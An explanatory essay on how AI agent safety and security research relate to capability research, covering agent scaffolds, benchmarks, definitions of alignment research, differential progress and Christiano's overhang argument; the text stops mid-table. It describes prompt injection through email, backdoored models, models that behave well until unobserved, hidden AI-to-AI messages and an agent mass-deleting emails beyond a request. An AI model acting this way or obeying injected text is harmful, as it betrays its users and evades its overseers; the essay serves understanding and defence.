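# Research that makes AI agents safe and secure, and research that makes them more capable

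## What it means to secure an agent, and what it means to improve one

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools in a loop. Agents write and run code, browse the web, send email and fill in forms, often without a person checking each step. Some research aims to make agents finish more tasks, or harder ones. Other research aims to stop them doing damage, whether through their own errors or because an attacker has taken control of them. It matters to people deciding which kind of research to do, fund or hire for how far they can pursue one without the other. That depends a good deal on how an agent works.

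### The parts of an agent

The term "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, pointed out in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, preferred to call an agent a compound system of connected parts. A definition based only on behaviour (planning, acting, remembering) would also cover a program that has learned to play Atari games, which poses very different risks.

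Suppose someone has an assistant that handles their email. The assistant is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text but cannot open a mailbox by itself. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and a set of tools. The tools might let the assistant search the mailbox, open messages, send replies or delete messages. Permissions determine what each tool can do, such as whether it can search every folder or only the inbox, and whether it can send email to anyone or only to known contacts.

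Now suppose the user asks the agent to forward the plumber's latest invoice to the accountant. The scaffold passes this request to the model, along with a description of the tools. The model produces a search command in a format the scaffold recognises. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text it has already given the model, and calls the model again. This time the model produces a command to open one of the messages, and in the next round a command to forward it. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply instead of a command, and the user need not have looked at any of the steps in between.

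That is the main reason agents raise problems that chatbots don't. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) observed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a developer can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but not an email that has already gone out. Errors also build on each other, since each action changes the mailbox that the model works from in the next round. Li and colleagues rank wrong inputs, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common failure when an agent uses a tool.

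Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the scaffold, and the environment, which limits what the agent can reach. Most security testing focuses on the model, but Anthropic thinks the scaffold and the environment matter more to how bad a failure will be. A mistake by an email assistant, or a successful attack on it, does far less damage if the assistant can reach only one folder than if the same model can reach the whole mailbox and a store of passwords. Much of the work of protecting agents therefore leaves the model unchanged, as does much of the work of improving their performance, because a better scaffold can get more out of the same model.

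### What a benchmark measures

Researchers usually compare agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the usual vocabulary. Each task has defined inputs and a definition of success, and a grader (often just a piece of code) scores the attempt. For an agent, the grader should look at the outcome. If the email assistant reports that it has cancelled a dentist's appointment, the grader should check whether the appointment is gone from the calendar. The score measures the combined performance of the model and the scaffold.

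SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark, gives agents real bug reports from public software projects and runs each project's tests on the proposed fix. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that scores had risen from 40% to over 80% in one year.

An average like that can hide inconsistent performance. An assistant that succeeds at a task three times out of four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Researchers use the term reliability for how consistently an agent performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Someone who trusts the assistant with their mail every day will probably care more about reliability than about the average.

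Security benchmarks add an attacker. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. An email assistant that refuses to open any email will score perfectly on this measure, so researchers also need to report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety and found that they often measure only safety. They also ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the four ranked the models similarly, so a safe result on one test is weak evidence of safety on another. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied NIST's draft guidance of January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot serve every purpose.

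### Capability, safety and security

Capability research is work whose main aim is that agents complete more tasks, or harder ones. The words "main aim" are carrying some weight there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a team that builds agents to score as high as possible. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its agent ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified. The team's purpose is to find out how dangerous current models could be in skilled hands, so by aim this is safety research, although the product is a very capable agent. (Researchers draw the line in other ways too, and some of those would sort this team differently.)

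Agent safety means keeping an agent from causing harm through its own errors or aims, or by obeying a harmful request. Agent security means keeping attackers from subverting an agent, its data or its permissions. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, attribute the difference to intent and explain it with an analogy from communications. When Alice sends Bob a message, noise on the line may garble it. She can guard against this with a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message and Bob recalculates from what he receives. If the two numbers differ, Bob knows there was an error. But a checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and can calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

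Similarly, if the email assistant checks the recipient's address again before sending, it will catch many mistakes but fewer attacks, since an attacker who can influence what the model does may also be able to influence the check.

Anthropic's letter gives an example of a pure safety failure. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only that person's emails from the last month. The agent deletes every email in both groups. There is no attacker, the user has no bad intentions, and the agent stays within its permissions. Anthropic argued that NIST's existing guidance had no category for this kind of failure, because it was based on the assumption that all harm comes from either an outside adversary or a person misusing the system.

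The typical security failure is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An email assistant is an obvious target because anyone who knows the address can send text that the model will read. The weakness comes from the loop described above, in which the scaffold feeds the contents of a message into the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include leading AI developers, calls prompt injection unsolved and one of the industry's biggest challenges in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

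Harmful requests fit the scheme less neatly. If a user asks the assistant to write and send fraudulent emails, there is a person with bad intent, as in a security problem, but nobody has subverted the agent. It has done what its own user asked and failed to refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by sorting risks by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system itself, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated.

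### Why researchers now group safety with security

One reason is that safety failures and security failures can cause each other. Qi and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that security is often a precondition of safety. For example, an attacker who hijacks an assistant can make it mail out its owner's tax records. Lin and colleagues add that a flaw in a model's own conduct, such as being too trusting, can make it easier to attack.

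Nichols and colleagues, who wrote for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, go further and argue that agents blur the traditional security distinction between attackers, defenders and assets. A model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its instructions are files that someone might steal or alter, but they are also parts of a system that can attack or defend. One of the three pillars of their research plan is therefore to protect the user's data and goals from the user's own agent.

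They separate this from incompetence. Suppose an agent compares health insurance policies and overlooks a fact that would have changed the user's mind. It may have failed at the task, but it pursued the user's goal. An agent set up to steer people towards one policy has betrayed that goal, even if it happens to recommend the policy that the user then picks. More capability might fix the first agent, but it would not fix the second and might make it more persuasive.

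Official bodies have also grouped safety with security. NIST's request lists attacks such as prompt injection, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective as security concerns. The AI Security Institute describes its work as "AI safety and security research". Its Autonomous Systems team studies whether models could escape human control, and its Safeguard Analysis team studies misuse, prompt injection and the poisoning of training data.

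The practical case for this is fairly strong when it comes to defence. If the email assistant cannot delete more than ten messages without approval, the limit holds whether the attempt to delete more results from a misread request, a misaligned model or a stranger's email. Shah and colleagues use the same idea when they propose treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, with access controls and monitoring taken from computer security.

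The case is weaker for testing. A researcher can estimate how often the assistant misreads requests by trying a fair sample of them, but an attacker will look for the one message that works. Qi and colleagues note that safety and security often call for different expertise and methods. Recent frameworks differ on whether to separate the two. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from a group led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines them separately but examines security for its effect on users' safety. *AgentDoG* (2026) drops the division and classifies each risk by its source, how the agent fails, and the resulting harm.

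### Seven projects on one assistant

The table lists seven things that a team might do to the email assistant.

| Project | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Train the model on longer chains of mailbox tasks, such as planning a trip from twenty messages | Capability |
| Add tools for the calendar and for attachments | Capability |
| Improve the scaffold's memory, so that the assistant keeps track of work over several days | Capability |
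| Let the assistant read only the folders that a task requires | Security |
| Train the model, or a separate filter, to resist instructions hidden in incoming mail | Security |
| Require the user's approval before any bulk deletion | Safety |
| Reduce the number of messages that the assistant deletes by mistake | Capability and safety |

Securing an agent and making it more capable are distinct aims, but work on one affects the other. Every new tool gives an attacker another way in, and a longer memory lets false information persist. Defences, in turn, tend to make an agent less useful or take time or money. An assistant confined to one folder will miss an invoice in another. Approval requests take the user's time, and Anthropic warns that people who face too many start to click through without reading.

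The last project belongs in both columns because a mistaken deletion is a failed task and also a harm. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities first among their remedies for AI mistakes, ahead of keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on actions and gradual release. There is room for improvement. Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which even the safest agent failed in its use of tools 23.9% of the time, although models from that time are now well out of date.

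However, a team could approach this project in two ways. It could train the model to understand ambiguous requests better, which capability researchers would recognise as normal work. Or it could train the model to notice that a request is ambiguous and ask, which would prevent the deletion without making the model any better at guessing what the user meant. Anthropic trains Claude to ask, and reports that Claude requests clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones.

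### A short history of the division

The safety of very powerful future AI systems began to draw attention in the mid-2000s. It became a research programme within ordinary machine learning around 2016, when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They focused on accidents, such as harmful side effects of a badly specified goal. As Lin and colleagues recount, they treated security against malicious people as a closely related but distinct field. The two communities then developed somewhat separately.

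From 2023 on, safety and security researchers both studied language-model agents with tools. That year, researchers described how instructions hidden in outside material could hijack applications built on language models, and the UK founded its AI Safety Institute. Li and colleagues count two benchmarks of agent safety from 2023 and 40 by early 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025. InjecAgent (2024), an early test of prompt injection, found GPT-4 vulnerable in 24% to 47% of cases.

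In February 2025 the British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", so the new name is poor evidence of a new research programme.

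NIST published a request for information on agent security on January 8, 2026, and in February it launched a programme of standards for agents that covers security, identity and the ability of different systems to work together, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In its March reply to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum called the field "still nascent". Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), replying for an association of computing research organisations in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, complained that security routinely gets much less priority than what an application can do. In May, NIST staff summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They found wide agreement that established cybersecurity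 practice needs adapting for agents, and that worries about security are holding back the adoption of agents.

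## Four ways to draw the line between the two kinds of research

A group of computing researchers complained to NIST that security gets less priority than what an application can do. They assumed that people can tell the two kinds of work apart. Often people can, but some cases are harder, such as the British team that builds high-scoring agents for the sake of safety. Researchers have used at least four criteria to sort such cases: the researcher's goal, the effect of the results, the character of the work, and how much safety it adds compared with capability.

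Most of the debate concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Alignment is only part of agent safety, and it leaves out most of agent security. The people in the debate also worry less about tools like email assistants than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and about losing control of it. Their criteria still apply to agents, but some give odd results when applied to them.

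### What the researcher is trying to do

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, prefers to classify research by its goals. He counts research as alignment research if its goals are mainly about making AI aligned, and as capability research if they are mainly about making AI more capable. He suggested this in a discussion of *Defining alignment research* (2024), a post by Richard Ngo, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had proposed a different definition. Anyone who defines capability research as work that mainly aims to help agents complete more tasks is applying Kokotajlo's criterion to agents.

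Kokotajlo wanted to persuade people rather than evaluate their papers. He hoped that researchers working out how to train an AGI would start asking whether it would be aligned if their colleagues built it with standard techniques. Drawing the line by goals suits that purpose because researchers usually say what their goals are and can judge them far more easily than the long-run effects of their work.

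Ngo tested the definition on some awkward cases. Someone who only wants to understand how neural networks work has neither goal. Kokotajlo agreed, and called that basic science. Someone who trains a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to study its alignment has an alignment goal, so the training run would count as alignment research. Ngo thought some of the people who scale up models at Anthropic probably think this way.

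Ngo's main example was Chris Olah, known for leading Anthropic's interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside a neural network. Ngo thought Olah had done more for alignment than almost anyone. After talking to him, Ngo was confident that Olah cared about alignment, but couldn't tell whether it made up 90% of his motivation or 10%, with curiosity about neural networks making up the rest. Ngo thought it would be very odd if someone could read all of Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher.

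Ngo also worried that funders and employers would use the definition to steer alignment research grants, workshop invitations and mentoring to people who expressed the right beliefs. He would rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by neural networks who rarely thinks about alignment than someone who cares a great deal about alignment but finds the networks dull. He cited Darwin and Newton as examples of what curiosity can do. Another participant preferred the second candidate because he thought people who aim to be useful get more out of their work, though he granted that they build on the findings of the curious. Yet another thought Olah's work was interesting but about as relevant to alignment as the work of top capability researchers. He said this followed from his own detailed view of the alignment problem, so reading the papers won't necessarily settle the matter either.

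Kokotajlo and Ngo disagreed less about grants than it seemed. Kokotajlo wrote that grantmakers should judge whether the proposed research looks useful for alignment, not what the researcher intends. His definition is for people deciding how to spend their own time, and most of Ngo's objections are to using it to judge others.

A stated goal can mislead even researchers who are judging their own work. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo recalls WebGPT, an early OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. People saw it as alignment work partly because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *A rocket interpretability analogy* raises the same problem for interpretability. It asks how keen researchers would be if they thought of their work as building tools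 that AI companies will use to make better products, rather than as saving the world, though the same project could do both.

### What the results do

It seems more sensible to classify research by its results than by the researcher's motives. Work then counts as safety research to the extent that it makes systems safer, and as capability research to the extent that it makes them more capable. A funder who wants fewer hijacked email assistants, for example, has no obvious reason to care why someone invented a defence.

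But nobody knows the results when they have to decide. *Defining alignment research* points out that physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to everything on Earth, and that Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to a theory about all of life. Ngo lists alignment techniques that also improve capability, or might. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, makes models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people check work that they could not check alone, can catch misbehaviour and produce better training data.

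People who agree about what a project would do can also disagree about whether those effects are good, and so about whether to fund it. Those who expect alignment to be very hard, such as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended work on language-model agents.

Some effects can't be seen, such as those of not publishing an idea. A member of ACS, a research group in Prague that studies alignment, gave an example in a reply to *What just happened?*. In early 2023 the group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to write out intermediate reasoning, and how scaffolds would obviously help. They saw these as easy ways to advance capability, so they wrote nothing about them and continued their theoretical work. If the ideas were as good as they thought, keeping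 quiet may have been one of the more consequential things they did that year. But they got almost no credit for it, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another participant pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something.

### Most AI research may be neither

Ngo has another objection to sorting research by its effects. Most machine-learning research improves performance in a fairly narrow domain, and the improvement is unlikely to carry over very far. He calls this applications research and thinks that, for someone concerned about AGI, it counts as neither alignment nor capability research.

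That makes headcounts unreliable. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared about 300 full-time technical safety researchers with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, or roughly 300 capability researchers for every safety researcher. The estimate is old and relies on attendance at a 2021 conference. If, for illustration, nine in ten of those 100,000 were doing applications research, the ratio would fall to about 33 to one. The same post compared about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team with about 400 at the whole company. This comes closer to counting the people who build general systems, but the 400 included staff who were not researchers.

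The number of safety researchers also depends on definitions. According to *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, most of the AI safety community works on things such as capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy and demonstrations. Counting only people who work directly on aligning superintelligent AI would give a number much smaller than 300, and the ratio would go back up. A headcount can still show that one group is much larger than another, but the exact ratio depends mostly on who classifies the researchers.

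Ngo's category of applications research is harder to apply to agents. A company that adapts an email assistant to handle its own invoices is doing applications research, even though this lets the agent complete more tasks. A team that improves the scaffold's memory might start with invoices and end up with something that helps every agent. Someone who leaves the company's project for safety work probably doesn't slow the arrival of AGI by much, but it is difficult to say whether the same is true of someone who leaves the memory project.

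### Worst cases and understanding

Ngo doubted that anyone could sort projects individually by their effects, so he proposed looking at the character of the work instead. He favoured two traits and made each an axis of a table of research fields.

The first way to draw the line is by whether research focuses on worst cases. Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent the worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may happen mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. An email assistant that leaks a tax return once in 50,000 messages would still have excellent average performance.

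The second trait is a scientific approach, which for Ngo means trying to understand how a system works, not only getting it to work. He thinks a good sign of this is that the research studies a model's cognition and not only its behaviour. In the mid-20th century, behaviourist psychologists held that nobody could study internal mental states scientifically, so they studied only patterns of reward and response. This view became untenable as evidence of complex behaviour built up. Ngo thinks machine learning is now about where psychology was in the 1950s.

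In his table, scaling (training bigger models) is in the corner for average-case engineering, and he defines capability research as work close to that corner. Agent foundations, a largely mathematical attempt to understand what it is for anything to have goals and act on them, is in the opposite corner, and he defines alignment research as work close to that one. RLHF is closer to the capability corner. He rates adversarial robustness, which tries to make models withstand deliberate attacks, as fully focused on worst cases, but classes it as engineering because the defences that work best tend to be unprincipled hacks.

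These traits are practical because a reviewer can look for them in a proposal without guessing at the applicant's motives or what the world will be like in ten years. But Ngo admits that exactly where each field belongs is subjective, and he accepted Kokotajlo's point that it matters whether a line of research is feasible. Kokotajlo didn't see much value in moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and thought it might even do harm.

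A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* liked the two axes but wanted to change both. The reviewer argued that research can look inside a model and still be shallow, for instance if it finds only that turning up some parameter improves the score, and that "average" is unclear until someone says what the average is over. The reviewer preferred to separate fragile methods, which are fine when people can fix failures as they go, from robust methods, which people need when even one failure is unacceptable. The point about averages matters a lot for agents. A test might show that an assistant handles 99.9% of ordinary email safely, but that result doesn't cover the emails an attacker would send.

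Ngo has since abandoned the distinction between alignment and capability research. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, listed "alignment research" among concepts too vague or confused to help people think clearly about AGI. In *What just happened?* he concluded that the distinction had lost most of its meaning, because people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had advanced capability so much in the name of alignment. He now considers research robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity do it.

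The second half of that standard requires judging the researcher, whereas two years earlier Ngo had told Kokotajlo to judge the work. Ngo looks for integrity, which he distinguishes from altruism, through evidence such as criticising powerful people when few others will. The ACS member objected that Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples, became known for his integrity by leaving OpenAI and warning about it, while someone with the foresight never to join would have struggled to get noticed.

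### Does the comparison with cybersecurity hold for agents?

Ngo argues for worst-case research partly by comparing it with cybersecurity. In an ideal world, he writes, most software engineering would count as cybersecurity work, because engineers would build security in by default. In practice, making a system highly secure takes different skills from ordinary software engineering, and it typically doesn't happen unless it is some team's main priority. He expects the same of AI. Good capability research might help with alignment in theory, but there is a lot of pressure to give up worst-case performance for better average performance.

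Ngo offers this as an analogy and has no data on agents. How well it holds depends on the part of the agent.

The comparison with ordinary computer security is almost literal for permissions, stored passwords and network access. An assistant that can read only the folders it needs follows least privilege, a standard security principle, and security engineers are the people who know how to set that up. The complaint to NIST about low priority fits Ngo's account, although it came from people with an interest in more security research.

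The model itself is harder to secure. An engineer can usually find and fix the faulty code in an ordinary program, but a model's flaws have no such line of code to fix. As long as the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from the text of an email, a security team has fewer ways to protect it than it would have with other software. Ngo acknowledges that testers who attack a model find only the failures they can provoke, and that formal proofs of safety would need major breakthroughs. So agents probably need a team that puts security first, but having one doesn't guarantee that they will be secure.

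If an assistant often deletes the wrong messages by mistake, its benchmark score drops, so the capability team has every reason to fix the problem and doesn't need a security mindset to do it. But if it deletes a whole mailbox once in 10,000 tasks, its average score barely changes, and Ngo's argument applies in full even though there is no attacker.

People with a separate skill don't have to work in a separate department. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the same comparison to argue for collaboration, since information security engineers work alongside other software engineers. It also cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Many early internet protocols had no security built in, and this still causes problems. A security team that first sees an agent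 when the scaffold is finished has probably missed most of the safety-critical decisions.

### Safety gained compared with capability gained

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose measuring the difference. They note that a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents, but can also do more damage if it has bad aims or a malicious user. A better result on a safety test is therefore not enough to show that research made a system safer overall, because the system may also have become more capable in general, with an unknown effect on safety. They call that general increase in capability a capabilities externality.

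Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful because it knows more, because it is better at judging how likely it is to be right, or because it is more honest about what it believes. The first is a gain in capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. Training on human preferences also mixes safety with capability, because users prefer smarter models.

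They ask researchers to report how much any new method improves a safety measure and how much it improves measures of general capability. Safety research should improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio, and ideally leave general capability unchanged. They take the broader idea of differential progress, which means improving safety more than general capability, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

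A literal ratio of safety gain to capability gain doesn't work very well. Suppose an email assistant completes 60% of its tasks and resists 50% of attacks, and a filter raises its resistance to 70% without changing how many tasks it completes. The safety gain is 20 points and the capability gain is zero, so the ratio is undefined, even though Hendrycks and Mazeika want this sort of result.

Elsewhere they ask whether a method makes a system safer than it would have been by default, and that gives a better measure. Write *C* for capability and *S* for safety, and let *f*(*C*) be the safety that ordinary models have at capability *C*. Then

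differential gain = *S* − *f*(*C*)

where *S* and *C* are the scores after the change. Suppose that among ordinary assistants, every 10 extra points of task completion come with 5 extra points of resistance, and that this assistant starts out typical.

| Change to the assistant | Tasks completed | Attacks resisted | Resistance expected by default | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
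| Add the filter | 60% | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Use a better model | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Use a better model trained to resist attacks | 80% | 70% | 60% | 10 |

The better model is safer than the old one, but only by the expected amount. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a real example from anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to notice inputs unlike anything it was trained on. More accurate classifiers tended to be better at this. A method that improved general capability made a classifier no safer than its accuracy would predict, while other methods improved detection without much gain in accuracy. Finding out whether agents follow a similar trend requires measurement.

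This is the only one of the four criteria that an experiment can test, but the result depends on the units. If an assistant goes from avoiding harmful deletions in 99% of tasks to 99.9%, it gains only 0.9 percentage points but makes 90% fewer harmful deletions. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale that would show this reduction, called nines of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) and *p* is the probability of success. On that scale, the assistant goes from 2 to 3. A researcher who reports percentage points and one who reports nines could reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

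*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. If so, a funder who insisted on a good score would favour research on attacks that are easy to count over research on questions such as whether an agent conceals its aims.

A score for one method also leaves out how the method affects the time available for other safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers who race spend less time at each level of capability, so they can expect to make less progress on safety before they reach the next. A method could do well on both of Hendrycks and Mazeika's measures and still let a company release its next agent six months early, leaving every other safety project six months less to prepare for it.

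Hendrycks and Mazeika are not persuaded when research teams say they have to advance capability because their motives are the purest or because some safety problems appear only in more capable systems. They doubt that any team can keep a large lead over the whole field, and say there are plenty of neglected problems to study in existing systems. Ngo's later criticism is that claims about differential progress are too easy to make, because so many futures are possible that a researcher can nearly always find one in which her favourite project helps. He compares such claims to an investor's promise to ride a bubble up and sell before it bursts. His criticism is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but it has less force against a measured result like the filter's.

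### When misuse and misalignment look the same

All four criteria leave open what "safety" covers, which is harder to define for agents. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk based on Ngo's research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse by people and misalignment of the AI itself. The distinction makes sense while AI is a tool. But a person misuses an agent by telling it to carry out a harmful task on its own, and after that first instruction it may behave just like an agent that came up with the task itself.

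The technical work overlaps as well. Many of the tools for monitoring an agent's behaviour would also work for monitoring its users. Detecting a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue other aims is similar to detecting a model with a backdoor, which behaves well until it meets a trigger that an attacker planted. In both cases, unknown inputs make the model act completely differently. A hidden message from one AI that makes another misbehave resembles a jailbreak, which is a prompt a person writes to get a model to ignore its rules. Ngo suggested the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and said that most of the time nobody needs to know which of them is in charge.

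The examples of the backdoor and the hidden message span both security and safety, since planting a backdoor is an attack on security and an agent with its own bad aims is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues prefer to keep the two separate. They object that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter, and argue that each field needs its own methods: robust testing and ethical alignment for safety, adversarial modelling and cryptography for security.

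Both sides have a point, because they are thinking of different failures. Ngo's argument works when a thief, a dishonest user or the agent itself is looking for a way round the defences. It does not cover an assistant that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong emails, because nobody is trying to get round anything. Asking whether a failure has an adversary, as Shah and colleagues do, may therefore be more useful than asking whether to call it safety or security. It can still matter afterwards who was responsible for the damage, since a company can close a dishonest user's account but has to retrain or withdraw a misaligned model.

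### Three agent projects

Suppose three teams are working on agents. The first builds a filter that removes hidden instructions from incoming email. The second publishes a benchmark of 500 difficult office tasks and scores agents on how many they complete. The third trains a model on long chains of tasks so that it makes fewer errors.

| Criterion | Prompt-injection filter | Office benchmark | Training on long tasks |
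|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's goal | Security | Depends on the team | Usually capability |
| Effect of the results | Security, and wider use of agents | Probably capability | Both |
| Character of the work | Worst-case, but engineering | Average-case, so capability | Average-case, so capability |
| Safety gain against capability gain | Good if utility holds up | No score | Poor, unless harmful errors fall faster than other errors |

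The filter is the easiest to classify. As Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, removing a weakness makes attacks harder, which deters some attackers even if it doesn't stop all of them. But NIST's staff found that security worries are holding back the adoption of agents, so a good filter would also lead companies to use more agents and give them more access. The work also counts as worst-case research only if the team tests the filter that way. A team that trains the filter on a list of known attacks and tests it on similar ones has measured average performance against past attackers.

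The benchmark is classified differently on almost every row. A government team might build it to find out when agents need tighter limits, and a developer might build the same one as a target for its agents. Whatever the team intends, a good public benchmark makes a research goal concrete and can attract a large community to it, so this one would probably lead to agents that are better at office work. The last criterion gives no score because a benchmark doesn't change any agent. If the team added an attacker and reported the attack success rate alongside the tasks completed, the benchmark would look much more like security research, and other people could use it to calculate the differential gain of their own methods.

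Whether the training project counts as safety research depends on the details. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that systems that plan over longer periods can achieve harder goals, but might also act more prudently and avoid steps that they can't undo. Suppose the training cuts failed tasks from 20% to 10%, and harmful mistakes from 2% to 1%. Both rates have halved, so the drop in harmful mistakes might be only what we'd expect from a better agent. If harmful mistakes had fallen to 0.2%, the training would have improved safety specifically.

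Even then, total harm depends on how people respond. If harmful mistakes fall from 2% to 1% of tasks, and users hand over three times as many tasks as a result, the number of harmful mistakes rises by half.

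## Arguments about whether each kind of research speeds up the other

If safety research leads an email assistant to make fewer harmful mistakes, people may give it more tasks. That extra use may also speed up capability research by bringing in money to pay for it. When one kind of research affects the other in this way, the effect is called a spillover. Spillovers can also run from capability to safety, for example when a better agent helps safety researchers run their experiments.

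Spillovers are hard to measure, so much of the debate consists of arguments about what would happen. Paul Christiano gave one of the more detailed arguments about agents in 2023.

### Why speeding up agents might do no harm

Christiano made the fairly narrow argument that ARC Evals (now METR), a team he supported, should publish more of its results from testing what language-model agents could do. Some people worried that publishing these results would help others build better agents. Christiano argued, for two reasons, that even if publication did speed up the development of agents, the effect might be neutral or mildly good.

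Christiano argued that agents seemed an unusually safe way to reach a given level of capability. The agents he had in mind broke a job into steps that a person could understand, and a language model carried out each step. If a user asked such an agent to forward an invoice, it would write down each step before taking it, and anyone could read what it wrote. At each step the model does roughly what it predicts a person would do, so it should avoid steps that people would find unacceptable. When the scaffold, the software around the model, does more of the work, a smaller model is enough. Developers could get the same capability from a larger model that works everything out internally, but Christiano worried more about that approach because a complex model might learn to behave well in training while having other aims.

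This compares two ways of building equally capable agents. It doesn't imply that a more capable agent is safer than a less capable one.

His other reason was that neglecting work on agents now makes later progress more dangerous. Suppose companies spend billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on turning them into agents. Cheap improvements to agents will pile up, and when somebody makes them, agents will improve suddenly, at a time when the underlying models are much stronger. Christiano called this an overhang. If researchers make the cheap improvements early, fewer are left for later, and progress will be slower when it is most dangerous.

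But he thought better agents would also attract investment to AI in general and leave less time to prepare for the risks. He was ambivalent about the net effect and tentatively guessed it was positive, but said he would strongly discourage anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. Capability researchers would look for the same improvements anyway, so a safety researcher who joined them would add little. His argument is a reason to worry less about side effects, but it gives someone who cares about safety little reason to take a job in capability research.

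Christiano argued for publishing mainly because people handle risks better when they know what agents can do. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing such information at five to ten times the harm from any acceleration. The people pushing hardest for progress already understand the models well, so outsiders learn the most from published tests. He also doubted that secrecy delays ideas by much. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that models do better when they write out their reasoning. If that is typical, the Prague group that kept quiet about scaffolds in early 2023 probably caused very little delay.

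As a compromise, ARC Evals published how many agents had completed each task, which made it harder for companies to compete over whose model came first.

### A day now against a day later

Christiano put rough numbers on the overhang argument. He guessed that if work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day, slower progress later would give back about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because many more people will be working on the risks and they can study systems much closer to the ones they worry about.

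Write *r* for the days returned later and *v* for the value of a later day, measured in days now. Then

net effect = *r* × *v* − 1

and his guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The table shows how the result changes with each input.

| Days returned later (*r*) | Later day worth 1 day now | Worth 2 days now | Worth 4 days now |
|---|---|---|---|
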